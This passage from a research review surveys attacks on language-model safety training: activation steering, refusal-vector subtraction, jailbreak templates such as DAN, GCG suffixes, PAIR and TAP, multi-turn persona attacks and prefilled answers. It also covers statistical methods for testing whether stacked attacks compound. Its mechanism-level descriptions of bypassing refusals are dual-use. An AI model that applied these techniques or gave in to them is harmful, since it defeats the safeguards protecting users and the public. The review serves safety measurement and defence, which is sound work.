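| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18 | 42 | 92 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 11 | 33 | 77 |

The last column is a form of best-of-N scoring, because the attack gets one attempt per layer at each request, from 28 attempts in the Qwen model to 80 in the largest Llama. This makes the score very sensitive to errors by the judge. If a judge mislabelled 5% of harmless answers as harmful, independently at each layer, a 32-layer model would score 81% even if no attempt had succeeded.

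The judge in this study, QwQ-32B, agreed with human labels on 79% of 100 sampled answers, compared with 69% for DeepSeek-v3 and 62% for GPT-4. Its errors are probably not independent, and successes clustered on the same requests across layers, so the inflation should be smaller than in the calculation. The column for the single most vulnerable layer is still safer to rely on.

That figure depends on which random vector the researchers drew. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, three draws gave 42%, 56% and 65%. When Gu and colleagues replaced the random vector with a direction computed from the model's own gradients, the rate at the most vulnerable layer reached 82%.

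The researchers rescaled the noise to have the same mean and spread as the activation they added it to, which also makes the two vectors equally long. Such perturbations are therefore not small, although the paper describes them as minor. Without the rescaling, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produced strings of repeated words.

Gu and colleagues compiled the successful cases into a benchmark called ASABench, named after their "activation steering attack". Each of its 4,862 entries contains a request, the layer of the edit, the model's original safe answer and the steered answer that the judge labelled unsafe. ASABench leaves out the failures, so it cannot be used to calculate how often steering succeeds on ordinary requests. It is more useful for training and testing defences, and Gu and colleagues set aside 40% of it for testing.

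### Steering towards compliance

One would expect a vector built to produce compliance to do more damage than random noise. Yet some models largely withstand it.

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) computed a compliance vector from 50 contrastive pairs, added it to Qwen 2.5 32B, and tested the model on 100 AdvBench requests. Without steering, the model complied with 1% of the requests. Compliance rose to 2%, 4%, 13% and 19% as they increased the steering strength in four steps.

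The safety training held up fairly well here, but the test was not severe. The method adds the vector at a single token position, while Korznikov and colleagues steered the whole prompt and answer. Fonseca Rivera and Africa also identified compliance by pattern matching, which does not reliably separate usable answers from nonsense. In a separate test on factual questions, 55% of the same model's answers were incoherent at the highest steering strength.

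Further training weakened this resistance. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model to report when someone had added a vector to its activations, and it detected 95.5% of the vectors in a test on new concepts. The ability to detect vectors did not protect the copy from their effects. It complied with 23% of harmful requests before steering and 55% at the highest strength, a rise of 32 percentage points, compared with 18 in the original model.

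Azizi and colleagues compared two smaller models. They built a vector meant to strengthen refusal and subtracted it, which should have the same effect as adding a compliance vector. GPT-4o-mini then sorted the answers into full compliance, partial compliance and refusal. The results, in per cent, were:

| Model | Steering | Full compliance | Partial compliance | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 2 | 4 | 94 |
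| Qwen2.5-7B | Refusal vector subtracted | 56 | 12 | 24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 2 | 6 | 92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Refusal vector subtracted | 2 | 31 | 67 |

(The published figures for the steered Qwen model add up to only 92%.)

Before steering, the two models looked equally safe. Afterwards, Qwen complied fully with more than half of the requests, while Llama's rate of full compliance did not change. Llama's training held only partly, since the model refused less often but still rarely gave a complete harmful answer. The test used 50 requests for Qwen and 100 for Llama, with steering applied at one layer of each model. The 54-point gap is far too large to be explained by chance, but another layer or steering strength might have narrowed it.

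### Why the figures disagree

Adding random vectors made Llama 3.1 8B give harmful answers to 4.6% of requests in Korznikov and colleagues' study and 42% in Gu and colleagues' study. The gap is partly due to Gu and colleagues adding longer vectors. They also reported the result for the most vulnerable layer, while Korznikov and colleagues averaged over many vectors at one layer. The two studies also used different judges. Gu and colleagues' judge labelled 18% of the unedited model's answers harmful, whereas Azizi and colleagues found 2% full and 6% partial compliance in the same model. Some of the 42% was therefore probably not caused by the added vectors.

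Simple judges can be even less accurate. Azizi and colleagues' keyword method classified 12% of Mistral 7B's unsteered answers as refusals, while GPT-4o-mini classified 52% of the same answers as refusals. Mistral often refuses by calling a request illegal and unethical, without using any phrase on the keyword list.

Changing both the steering strength and the method of judging refusals can change how effective a vector appears. In the table above, subtracting the refusal vector left Qwen refusing 24% of requests. In another of the paper's tests, at the same layer but with stronger steering and the keyword method, the model refused 68%.

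Adding a vector can also have the opposite of the intended effect. When Azizi and colleagues added the refusal vector, refusals of harmful requests fell from 78% to as low as 36% in Qwen, and from 62% to as low as 24% in Llama. They attribute this to a small part of the vector, 1% to 5% of its squared length, that lies along directions in which slight changes affect the output strongly and erratically. Adding the vector without that part raised refusals to between 88% and 98% in Qwen and to about 75% in Llama.

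The two models still responded differently to the cleaned vector. Subtracting it brought full compliance to 66% in Qwen but only 3% in Llama. The difference is probably due to the models themselves or the layers the researchers chose, not to this flaw in the vector.

The risk from steering depends on who is doing it. A developer with a benign purpose picks one vector and one strength, so the average for random vectors, a few per cent, is a reasonable first estimate of the risk on plain harmful requests, though particular vectors can be much worse. An attacker trying to break an open-weight model can try other edits, and the 2% for Llama-3.1-8B shows only that one vector failed at one setting. Gu and colleagues' gradient-based edit got harmful answers from the same model on 82% of requests, though that count comes from a less reliable judge.

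## Jailbreak prompts and prefilled answers

Jailbreak prompts and prefilled answers change only the text a model reads, so they need no access to its activations.

### Families of jailbreak prompts

Many jailbreaks are fixed templates into which an attacker can insert any request. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) studied templates that forbid typical refusal wording and templates that demand an opening phrase of agreement. Such an instruction looks harmless on its own, so the model tends to follow it. Once it has, an answer fits the preceding text much better than a refusal.

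The exact instruction affects whether a jailbreak works. GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers when Wei and colleagues replaced the demanded phrase with a plain greeting, and also when they reversed the rules about wording to encourage apologies.

In these templates, training to follow instructions works against safety training. Other jailbreaks work because pretraining includes far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model may therefore understand a request written as code or in an unusual encoding without having learned to refuse it in that form. Attacks built on these two weaknesses succeeded on over 96% of the requests tested on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, then leading models.

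In a persona prompt, the user tells the model to play a character who ignores the model's usual rules. The prompt for the best-known persona, DAN (short for "do anything now"), includes long instructions for playing the character and a requirement that the answer open in a particular way, so a single prompt can combine techniques.

Automated search finds new jailbreak prompts without a person having to write them. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced GCG, which looks for a string of tokens that, when appended to any request, makes the model respond affirmatively. The search uses the model's gradients, so it needs the weights. The gibberish suffix that Arditi and colleagues studied is an attack of this type.

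PAIR, from Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, needs only the ability to send prompts. An attacker model rewrites the request in ordinary language, the target model answers, and a judge scores the answer. If the attempt fails, the attacker model receives the answer and the score and tries again. The success rates, in per cent, were:

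| Target | PAIR | GCG | Ten popular templates (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 88 | 56 | 56 |
| Llama-2 7B | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 48 | No access to weights | 3 |
| Claude 2 | 0 | No access to weights | 0 |

PAIR used at most 90 queries per request, and GCG used about 256,000. The judge, Llama Guard, could have biased the results in either direction. In a check against human labels, it missed 47% of successful jailbreaks, which would make the measured success rates too low. It also wrongly accepted 7% of the other answers, which could make PAIR's rate too high because PAIR makes up to 90 attempts per request and stops at the first answer the judge accepts.

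*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduces TAP, an extension of PAIR. At each step, the attacker model writes several variations, and an evaluator model discards those that seem unlikely to work. TAP succeeded on 90% of requests to GPT-4, compared with 60% for the best earlier method, and needed fewer queries. With only one variation per step, its success rate against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%.

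Newer models remain vulnerable to adversarial prompts, particularly over several turns of conversation. Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, tested eight open-weight models for Cisco. On average, single prompts succeeded 13% of the time, while conversations, in which the attacker can adapt to the model's replies, succeeded 64% of the time. The success rate of conversations built around a persona ranged from 20% against Gemma 3 1B to 92% against Mistral Large 2. The researchers attribute Gemma's result to Google's emphasis on safety, but Gemma was also by far the smallest model in the test. Cisco sells protection against such attacks. The researchers also warn that their language-model judge may have counted some failed attacks as successes and some successful ones as failures.

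The same pattern appears in models from companies that mostly keep their weights private. Cybersecurity Dive describes a later Cisco test of 15 leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Attack success rates ranged from 2% to 65% for single prompts and from 8% to 88% for conversations.

### Shallow alignment

Several of these attacks aim at the first words of the answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, explain why this works so well. Let $x$ be a harmful request and $h$ a harmful answer to it, and split the answer after its first $k$ tokens. The probability that the model writes the whole answer is

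$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_{\le k} \mid x)\; P(h_{>k} \mid x,\, h_{\le k})$$

The probability of a whole answer is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the continuation given that opening. Training can make the whole answer very unlikely by lowering only the probability of the opening. If the opening has a probability of 0.001 and the continuation 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of 0.0009. But if someone prefills the opening, its low probability no longer matters, and the model produces the continuation with a probability of 0.9.

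Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment. To look for it, they compared the next-token probabilities of safety-trained Llama 2 and Gemma models with those of their base models at each position in a set of harmful answers. The probabilities differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that.

Prefilling an answer with a refusal, the reverse of a prefill attack, can reduce harmful answers. The Llama-2 7B base model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 69% of 330 harmful instructions. When researchers started its answers with a short refusal, the rate fell to 2%. The base model had already learned in pretraining how text that begins with a refusal tends to continue, so safety training could achieve most of its visible effect just by making that opening more likely.

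The usual training methods do little to teach a model to refuse after it has begun a harmful answer. In supervised fine-tuning, people write the example answers, and hardly anyone would write half a harmful answer followed by a refusal. Reinforcement learning scores answers the model writes itself. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalizes it for continuing from one.

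As a test of the explanation, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama-2 7B chat model on 256 examples in which a refusal interrupts a harmful answer, mixed with ordinary examples to preserve its other behaviour. They then prefilled the first tokens of harmful answers. The attack success rates, in per cent, were:

| Tokens prefilled | Original chat model | After the extra training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1 | 2.8 |
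| 10 | 51.5 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 56.1 | 3.4 |
| 40 | 57.0 | 4.5 |

Just five tokens got harmful answers to 42% of requests from a model that otherwise refuses nearly all of them. The extra training closely resembles the attack, so the model may have learned to handle this particular situation without becoming safer in general. But it also reduced GCG's success on AdvBench requests from 66% to 19%, which is harder to explain that way. (The 66% is far above the 2% that Chao and colleagues found for GCG on the same model, with different requests and a different judge.)

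These models date from 2023 and 2024. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) finds a similar weakness in standard DPO. It measures how strongly training suppresses each token of an unsafe answer. Between positions 20 and 100, suppression averaged 3.3 for standard DPO and 9.0 for a method that trains the model in stages. The staged method also resisted prefilling better. Standard DPO therefore has some effect deep into an answer, and the shallowness of alignment is a matter of degree.

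### Prefilling fifty models

*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) is the largest study of prefilling so far. It tested 50 open-weight models on 179 clearly harmful requests, most of them about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each model faced 115 attempts per request, using five variants of each of 23 prefilling strategies. An attempt counted as successful only if two separate judges both rated the answer as harmful, one of them on a scale of how much it would help.

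With so many attempts, some models would eventually give a harmful answer without any prefill, so the researchers also sent each plain request 115 times. DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of these requests, so prefilling could add at most 17 percentage points. Kimi-K2-Thinking and Qwen3-Next refused the plain requests far more consistently, and most of their increase came from the prefill.

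With all strategies combined, prefilling succeeded on nearly 100% of requests for almost every recent model and on 75% for Qwen3-Next Thinking, the most resistant. Larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones from the same family. With only the best strategy for each model, and still five attempts per request, prefilling succeeded on 74% of requests for GLM-4.7 and on over 90% for four of the other large models.

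Across six large models, the best strategy averaged 74%, while a generic phrase of agreement averaged 20%. Recent models apparently recover from a weak opening quite often, which is some progress since Llama 2. Under the simplest form of the shallow-alignment account, any agreeable opening would be enough.

Successful attacks are harder to count for models that write out their reasoning before answering. After a prefill at the start of the reasoning, several of these models wrote harmful instructions in the reasoning but refused in the final answer. Struppek and colleagues counted these cases as successes, which seems right for open-weight models, because the person running the model can read the reasoning.

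OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B resisted this better than the others, with an attack success rate of 25%. When the researchers made it skip its reasoning and prefilled the final answer instead, the rate rose to at least 99%. But skipping the reasoning also lowered the model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems by 10 to 54 percentage points under almost every strategy. A prefill tailored to the model succeeded on 92% of the harmful requests and lowered accuracy by only about 5 points.

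The study also compared prefilling with refusal ablation, using edited versions of three of the models. The edited Qwen3-Next Thinking gave harmful answers to 78% of requests, Qwen3-Next Instruct to 92% and GPT-OSS 120B to 98%. These rates were roughly the same as those for prefilling with all strategies available. GPT-5.2, acting as a judge of detail and clarity, usually preferred the prefilled answers for GPT-OSS but the edited models' answers for both versions of Qwen3-Next. The study did not check whether the harmful answers were factually correct, and the requests were fairly general and needed little reasoning.

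For most of these models, then, prefilling alone is enough, as refusal ablation was for many models in the earlier experiments. (The section "Refusal removal combined with a prefilled answer" covers studies that use the two together.)

### What prompts change inside the model

Zhao and colleagues showed that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. *HARC* uses the same two directions to compare three jailbreaks. The researchers took prompts that had succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B and measured how strongly the activations pointed along each direction before the answer began:

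| Jailbreak | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| DAN (persona) | High | Low |
| PAIR (rewritten request) | Low | High |
| CodeAttack (request disguised as code) | Low | Low |

With the persona, the model still represents the request as harmful but does not move towards refusing it. PAIR hides the harm by rewriting the request, and CodeAttack makes the request look much like a harmless one on both measures.

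The PAIR result is puzzling because the model answered despite a high reading along the refusal direction, so a high reading evidently does not guarantee a refusal. The pattern was less clear in Qwen2.5 7B, where DAN and PAIR both left moderate to high readings on both directions, although CodeAttack again resembled harmless text.

Harm recognition returns once the model starts writing. During answers to DAN and PAIR prompts, both signals rose to about their level in ordinary harmful answers, but they rose less with CodeAttack. *HARC* measures each group at the token where its signals peak, which favours strong readings, so the recovery may be less pronounced over the whole answer.

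*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) also found that a model can continue a harmful answer while its activations still contain information that the content is harmful, but it found this information in a different place. The study inserted the formatting tokens that normally mark the start of an answer into the middle of a harmful one. The activations at those tokens separated harmful from harmless answers more and more clearly as the answer went on. The activations at the answer's own tokens gave a much weaker signal.

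### Whether a prompt and an edit overlap

These differences between jailbreaks affect how much an activation edit could add. Refusal ablation removes the refusal signal. A DAN prompt also lowers that signal, so the persona adds little after a complete ablation. PAIR lowers the harmfulness signal and leaves the refusal signal high, so ablation and PAIR act on different parts of the process. If the model still refuses some requests after ablation, rewriting them with PAIR might get it to comply. CodeAttack lowers both signals, so ablation probably adds less.

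Two interventions on the same signal can still work better together if each is too weak alone. For example, a model might refuse whenever its refusal signal is above 4, and a harmful request might produce a signal of 7. If a persona prompt and a steering vector each lower the signal by 2, neither works alone, but together they lower it to 3 and the model answers. Overlap therefore rules out a gain only when one of the interventions already prevents nearly all refusals by itself.

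A prefilled answer skips the point where the model would normally refuse. Some models still go on to refuse after a compliant opening, so an activation edit that weakens refusal later in the answer could complement the prefill.

These predictions are based on average signals, and a gain can be measured only if the scores leave room for one. The scores for jailbreak prompts leave some room. In *HARC*'s tests, PAIR prompts scored 0.47 against Llama 3.1 8B and 0.75 against Qwen2.5 7B, while CodeAttack scored 0.35 and 0.42. The paper calls these figures attack success rates, but they are average harmfulness ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, so 0.47 does not mean that 47% of the attacks succeeded.

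### Identically trained models

How well a prompt and an edit combine in one model may depend on chance in that model's training. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how much chance matters for prompts. For each of 25 sets of pretraining data, they took three models with 1 billion parameters whose pretraining differed only in the random seed, which determines the initial weights and the order of the data. They then gave two copies of each model the same safety training with the examples in a different order, making 150 models in all.

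Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. For every prompt, the researchers calculated how often the model did not refuse. They correlated these rates between pairs of models, correcting for sampling noise. A correlation of 1 would mean that two models have the same pattern of weaknesses.

| What differs between the two models | Average correlation | Best template on one is also best on the other |
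|---|---|---|
| Order of the safety training examples | 0.984 | 67% |
| Pretraining seed as well | 0.811 | 27% |
| Pretraining data as well | 0.779 | Not reported |

A new pretraining run on the same data changed the pattern much more than also switching to different data did. Repeating a run with its original seed on other hardware did not restore the pattern, and the correlation was only 0.844. Tiny differences in how the processors calculate are apparently enough to change the course of training. The pattern is so distinctive that a random set of 50 prompts was enough to identify which of 75 pretraining runs a model came from 98% of the time.

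The data mattered more for how often a model failed overall, accounting for about half of the variation between models. Strong prompts largely carry over. The tenth of prompts that worked best on one model worked only about 7% less often on another model with the same pretraining data. The ranking changes most. When one template led another by 10 to 20 points on one model, the order reversed about a quarter of the time on a model from another pretraining run.

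The study's judge missed many refusals, and a check against human labels lowered its average non-refusal rate from 53% to 28%. Human labels on four of the models still showed the difference between pretraining runs, though with a wide margin of error. The result is less certain to apply to the far larger models people use, since nobody has repeated the experiment with several pretraining runs at that size.

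This variation doesn't hinder someone attacking a released open-weight model, because every downloaded copy has the same weights and a prompt that works on one should work on all of them. It matters more for research on combined interventions, because if a study tests the prompt on one model and the prompt with an edit on another, a difference of 10 or 20 points could come from the pretraining runs alone, even if both models had the same training data.

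## How to tell whether two interventions compound

Two interventions compound if together they get more harmful answers than expected from their separate effects. Testing for this requires the success rate of each intervention alone and a rule for calculating the expected combined rate from those rates.

### The four cells

Researchers measure the attack success rate for one model and one set of harmful requests with no intervention ($p_0$), with only the activation edit ($p_1$), with only the adversarial prompt ($p_2$) and with both ($p_{12}$). The judge, sampling settings and number of attempts per request should stay the same throughout. A prefilled answer can replace the adversarial prompt.

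The first cell, with neither intervention, is needed even though safety-trained models refuse most plain requests. Suppose a model answers 15% of these requests with no intervention and 25% with either intervention alone. Each intervention adds 10 points, so the expected rate for both is 35% if their effects add, and a measured 45% is well above that. Without the first cell, a reader might add 25% and 25% to get 50% and wrongly conclude that the combined effect is less than the sum.

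### A threshold model

The following model is an illustration, much simpler than any real network. It computes a score $w \cdot h$ from its activation $h$, using a fixed vector $w$, and refuses while the score stays above a threshold. Xiong and colleagues use a similar picture to explain how steering for a harmless purpose could weaken refusal. Adding a steering vector $v$ at strength $\alpha$ changes the score to

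$$w \cdot (h + \alpha v) = w \cdot h + \alpha\, w \cdot v$$

If $w \cdot v$ is negative, the edit lowers the score of every request by the same amount, whatever the developer built $v$ to do. A jailbreak prompt also shifts the score, because different text produces a different $h$.

In the previous section's example, a request with a refusal signal of 7 fell below a threshold of 4 only when a prompt and a steering vector each lowered it by 2. The model here gives the same numbers if $w$ is (0.6, 0.8) and the request is the one about picking a stranger's lock, whose activation is (5, 5). The steering vector could be (−2, −1) at a strength of 1, perhaps meant to produce JSON.

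An attack success rate covers many requests, and some are closer to the threshold than others. Take ten harmful requests whose scores exceed the threshold by 1, 2.5, 2.8, 3, 3.2, 3.4, 3.6, 3.8, 4.5 and 5. The same edit and prompt give these results:

| | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Without the edit | 0 of 10 answered | 1 of 10 |
| With the edit | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

A developer who tested only the edit would see one harmful answer in ten and might accept that rate. But the edit also cut the safety margin, the average distance to the threshold, from about 3.3 to 1.3. The success rate counts only the requests that cross the threshold, so it doesn't measure how much closer the other nine have moved to it.

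Real refusals are less tidy, as the PAIR prompts that worked despite a high refusal signal showed.

### More than which sum?

In the ten-request example, the edit and the prompt don't interact. Each lowers the score by 2, and together they lower it by 4. But the success rate is 10% with either one alone and 80% with both. Whether the combined effect is "more than the sum" therefore depends on which quantity one adds, and there are at least three reasonable choices.

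The first is to add percentage points, which predicts

$$p_{12} = p_1 + p_2 - p_0$$

The second treats the interventions as independent chances. The edit leaves a certain share of the original refusals standing, the prompt leaves another share, and the prediction multiplies the two:

$$p_{12} = 1 - \frac{(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}{1-p_0}$$

The third adds log-odds. The odds of a harmful answer are $o = p/(1-p)$, so a rate of 20% means odds of 0.25. Adding the logarithms of the odds amounts to multiplying the odds themselves:

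$$o_{12} = \frac{o_1\, o_2}{o_0}$$

This rule follows from the threshold model if the requests' scores have a logistic distribution, which is shaped much like a normal distribution. The rule can't be used when $p_0$ is zero, as in the ten-request example, because it would require dividing by zero.

There is some direct evidence for log-odds. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked Llama 3.1 8B yes-or-no questions about personas such as a psychopath. They varied the number $N$ of example answers in the prompt, up to 128, and the strength $m$ of a steering vector for the persona. A formula in which the two effects simply add fitted the results:

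$$\log o = a\,m + b + c\,N^{k}$$

The other letters are constants estimated from the data. The formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. Near the boundary between the two behaviours, a small change in the prompt or the steering could switch the model's answer. The formula failed for very strong steering. It describes agreement with short statements, so log-odds are only a sensible first guess for refusal.

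Whether published results show an interaction can depend on the scale. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* reports that steering typically moved attack success by less than 15 points on plain harmful requests, but often raised it by more than 30 points when the requests came with a jailbreak template. A gap that large can appear even when the edit and the jailbreak don't interact on the odds scale. An edit that always multiplies the odds of success by four would raise a rate of 3% to 11%, a gain of 8 points, and a rate of 40% to 73%, a gain of 33 points. The second gain is larger only because the jailbreak had already brought many requests near the threshold.

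### Two worked cases

Two published tables each contain all four cells. In case one, Kuo and colleagues used refusal ablation and a prefilled answer to attack a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a protective training method called SEAM. In case two, Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, steered Llama 3.1 8B to reduce needless refusals and then tested it with jailbreak prompts. The measured rates come from the papers, and the predictions are new calculations from those rates. All figures are in per cent.

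| | Case one | Case two |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3 | 3 |
| Edit only | 41 | 7 |
| Prefill or prompt only | 20 | 45 |
| **Both, measured** | **80** | **73** |
| Predicted by adding points | 58 | 49 |
| Predicted by independent chances | 51 | 47 |
| Predicted by adding log-odds | 85 | 67 |

(Goyal and Daumé report safety as one minus a harmfulness score from the classifier Llama Guard 2. The table treats that score as the share of harmful answers.)

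In case one, the odds are 0.031 with neither intervention, 0.69 with the edit and 0.25 with the prefill. If the effects add in log-odds, the odds with both are 0.69 × 0.25 / 0.031 = 5.6, which is a rate of 85%.

Both combinations exceed the first two predictions by more than 20 points. Case one falls 5 points short of the log-odds prediction, and case two exceeds it by 6. But the log-odds prediction is very sensitive to the unmodified model's harmful-answer rate. If that rate had been 2% instead of 3% in case two, the prediction would be 75%, slightly above the measured rate. At most, these numbers support the claim that each intervention used up part of the same margin, and they give no good evidence of any further interaction.

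Counting the requests that needed both interventions avoids the question of scale. In case one, the edit alone worked on 41% of the requests and the prefill alone on 20%, so at most 61% could be broken by at least one of them alone. The combination worked on 80%, so at least 19% of the requests needed both. The same subtraction gives at least 21% in case two. This result matters most for the claim that safety training fails under stacked interventions, because neither intervention worked on these requests by itself. The calculation assumes that the judge is accurate and that a repeated attempt would give the same result.

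### Ceilings and small samples

When one intervention already produces harmful answers to almost every request, a second has little room to show an effect. Kuo and colleagues' unprotected Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 5% of AdvBench requests with neither intervention, 10% with a prefill, 97% after ablation, and 99% with both. Adding the prefill's 5-point increase to the 97% would predict an impossible 102%. On another set of requests, adding the prefill after ablation raised the rate from 85% to 86%. Neither result is evidence that the two interventions fail to compound in models where ablation is less effective.

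Sampling error is another problem. With 50 requests and a true rate of 20%, chance typically moves the measured rate by about 6 percentage points, and the 95% range extends 11 points either way. With 100 requests, it extends 8 points.

Xiong and colleagues used 50 requests in one comparison on Llama-2 7B. Steering the model toward compliance raised the success rate of the PAIR attack from 10% to 20%, or five more requests. Even if all five requests that succeeded without steering also succeeded with it, chance would produce a change this lopsided about once in 16 times. The success rate of TAP, a related attack, rose from 20% to 34%, or seven more requests. This is stronger evidence, because under the same favorable assumption chance would produce such a change about once in 64 times.

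A test for compounding is noisier than a comparison of two rates because it combines the errors of four rates. If each rate in case one came from 100 separate requests, the combined effect would exceed the sum of the separate effects by 22 points, give or take 15. With 50 requests per rate, the excess would be 22 points, give or take 21, which is barely distinguishable from zero. Using the same requests for all four rates usually narrows these ranges. Adding more prompts helps less than the total suggests. Goyal and Daumé's 2,500 jailbreak prompts come from 100 requests and 25 jailbreak texts, so many of the results are correlated.

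### Errors by the judge

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for how a judge's mistakes change a success rate. If the judge catches a share $t$ of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the harmless ones, a true rate $p$ will on average appear as

$$t\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

In one example, two systems both have a true failure rate of 50%, and the judge labels 80% of each system's answers correctly. But it makes different kinds of mistakes on the two, so one system appears to fail 46% of the time and the other 60%.

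The formula implies that if $t$ and $f$ are the same in all four cells, the false alarms cancel when one adds points, and the measured excess is the true excess multiplied by $t - f$. A judge that catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones would turn a 22-point excess into about 18 points.

Log-odds don't provide this protection. True rates of 3% with neither intervention, 20% and 41% with each alone, and 85% with both fit the log-odds rule exactly. A judge that caught every harmful answer but also flagged 5% of the harmless ones would report 8%, 24%, 44% and 86%. The rule predicts only 74% from the first three reported rates, so the judge's false positives would create 12 points of apparent compounding.

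Unequal errors are worse because they can create an excess on any scale, and they seem to be common. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 answers that four open models gave to plain and adversarial prompts. An automatic judge had flagged every answer as harmful, but the human labellers agreed with the judge on only 1,437. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four other judges did little better than chance on average. The HarmBench classifier, which Kuo and colleagues also used, had an accuracy as low as 45% on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain requests, and 58% on those of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

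Those figures overstate how often judges err in ordinary use. People reviewed only answers that one judge had already marked as harmful, so the sample leaves out the plain refusals that judges classify easily. It also leaves out any harmful answers that the first judge missed. But the errors clearly vary with the model and the attack, which makes the four cells hard to compare. Taking a vote among judges does not reliably fix this, since on some requests nearly all the judges agreed and were wrong.

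Counting refusal phrases takes less compute than running a classifier or judge model, but is generally less accurate. Young compared a keyword count with WildGuard, a classifier that detects refusals, on models before and after refusal removal. The two methods matched on average across models, but differed by an average of 7 points on individual models. Young also cites earlier measurements of agreement with human labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Keyword counts scored 0.37, WildGuard 0.61, and judges fine-tuned for the task about 0.81. On unmodified models, keyword counts came within 6 points of a GPT-4 judge, and Young suggests that large gaps may appear only after a model is edited. If so, keyword counts would be fairly accurate in the two cells with an unedited model and unreliable in the two with an edited one.

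Incoherent answers can cause the largest scoring errors. Of 120 collapsed answers from Dang and Ngo's edited Gemma 2 9B, the HarmBench classifier labeled 1.7% harmful and Llama Guard 3 labeled 98.3% harmful. The condition that combines both interventions is probably the most prone to these errors, because it pushes the model furthest from the text it normally handles.

Dang and Ngo counted an answer as collapsed if a standard compression program could shrink it to less than a fifth of its length. They treated such answers as failed attacks and reported their share separately. This reduced the false 46-point effect mentioned earlier to less than 2 points. The test detects repetition, so it can miss incoherent text that doesn't repeat itself.

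### Unequal numbers of attempts

If each attempt at an attack succeeds independently with probability $p$, at least one of $K$ attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a published comparison in which one method had 392 attempts at each request and the other had one. With 392 attempts, even a 1% chance per attempt gives a 98% chance of at least one success.

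They also sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, with more random sampling. Without any jailbreak, their judge counted at least one answer as a success for 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported 31% for single attempts at the same requests, and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 attempts each. The two studies used different judges, and some of the requests were barely harmful (one asked for tips on using adult dating apps), but repetition alone evidently accounts for much of what a jailbreak seems to achieve.

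Extra attempts also give the judge more chances to raise a false alarm. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack that tried very many random variations of a prompt had the highest success rate before correcting for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first.

Case one has this problem because its 41% for ablation counts a request as broken if any of 84 versions of the edit worked, whereas the prefill was a single fixed text. One randomly chosen version of the edit broke only 2% of requests, and trying 20 versions broke 19%. If the attempts were independent, a 2% success rate would have led to 82% of requests being broken after 84 attempts, rather than 41%, so the successes must have clustered on the same requests.

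The combined attack presumably used the same 84 versions of the edit, which gave it 84 attempts with the prefill in place. Some of its 80% may therefore come from repeatedly disturbing a prefilled model rather than from removing refusal in particular. The "at least 19%" that needed both interventions is uncertain for the same reason. A fairer test would choose one version of the edit using a separate set of requests, then apply it once per test request in both edited cells. Case two comes closer, because Goyal and Daumé used one steering setting throughout and averaged over the jailbreak prompts instead of counting only the best.

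## Useful steering combined with jailbreak prompts

A developer who steers a model for a harmless purpose may unintentionally make it more vulnerable to jailbreak prompts. Whether they notice in time depends on what they test before release.

### Three kinds of specificity

Goyal and Daumé call an intervention specific if it changes its target and nothing else. They distinguish three kinds of specificity:

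- General specificity means that the model stays fluent and keeps its unrelated abilities, such as solving mathematics problems.
- Control specificity means that it keeps the behaviour most closely related to the target. For a vector meant to reduce false refusals, that is refusing requests that really are harmful.
- Robust specificity means that this related behaviour also survives unusual or hostile inputs, such as harmful requests with a jailbreak attached.

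Suppose a steering vector stops a model from refusing to explain how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The vector has control specificity if the model still refuses to explain how to make a bomb, and robust specificity if it also refuses when the bomb request follows a persona prompt. Goyal and Daumé reviewed 12 earlier steering papers and found that none had tested robust specificity.

They tested five ways of building a vector to reduce false refusals. The first was difference-in-means. The second used the weights of a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to separate two sets of activations. The third adjusted the vector directly until adding it made the desired answers more likely, and the fourth combined that objective with the probe's. The fifth, partial orthogonalisation, is meant to separate false refusals from justified ones before any editing.

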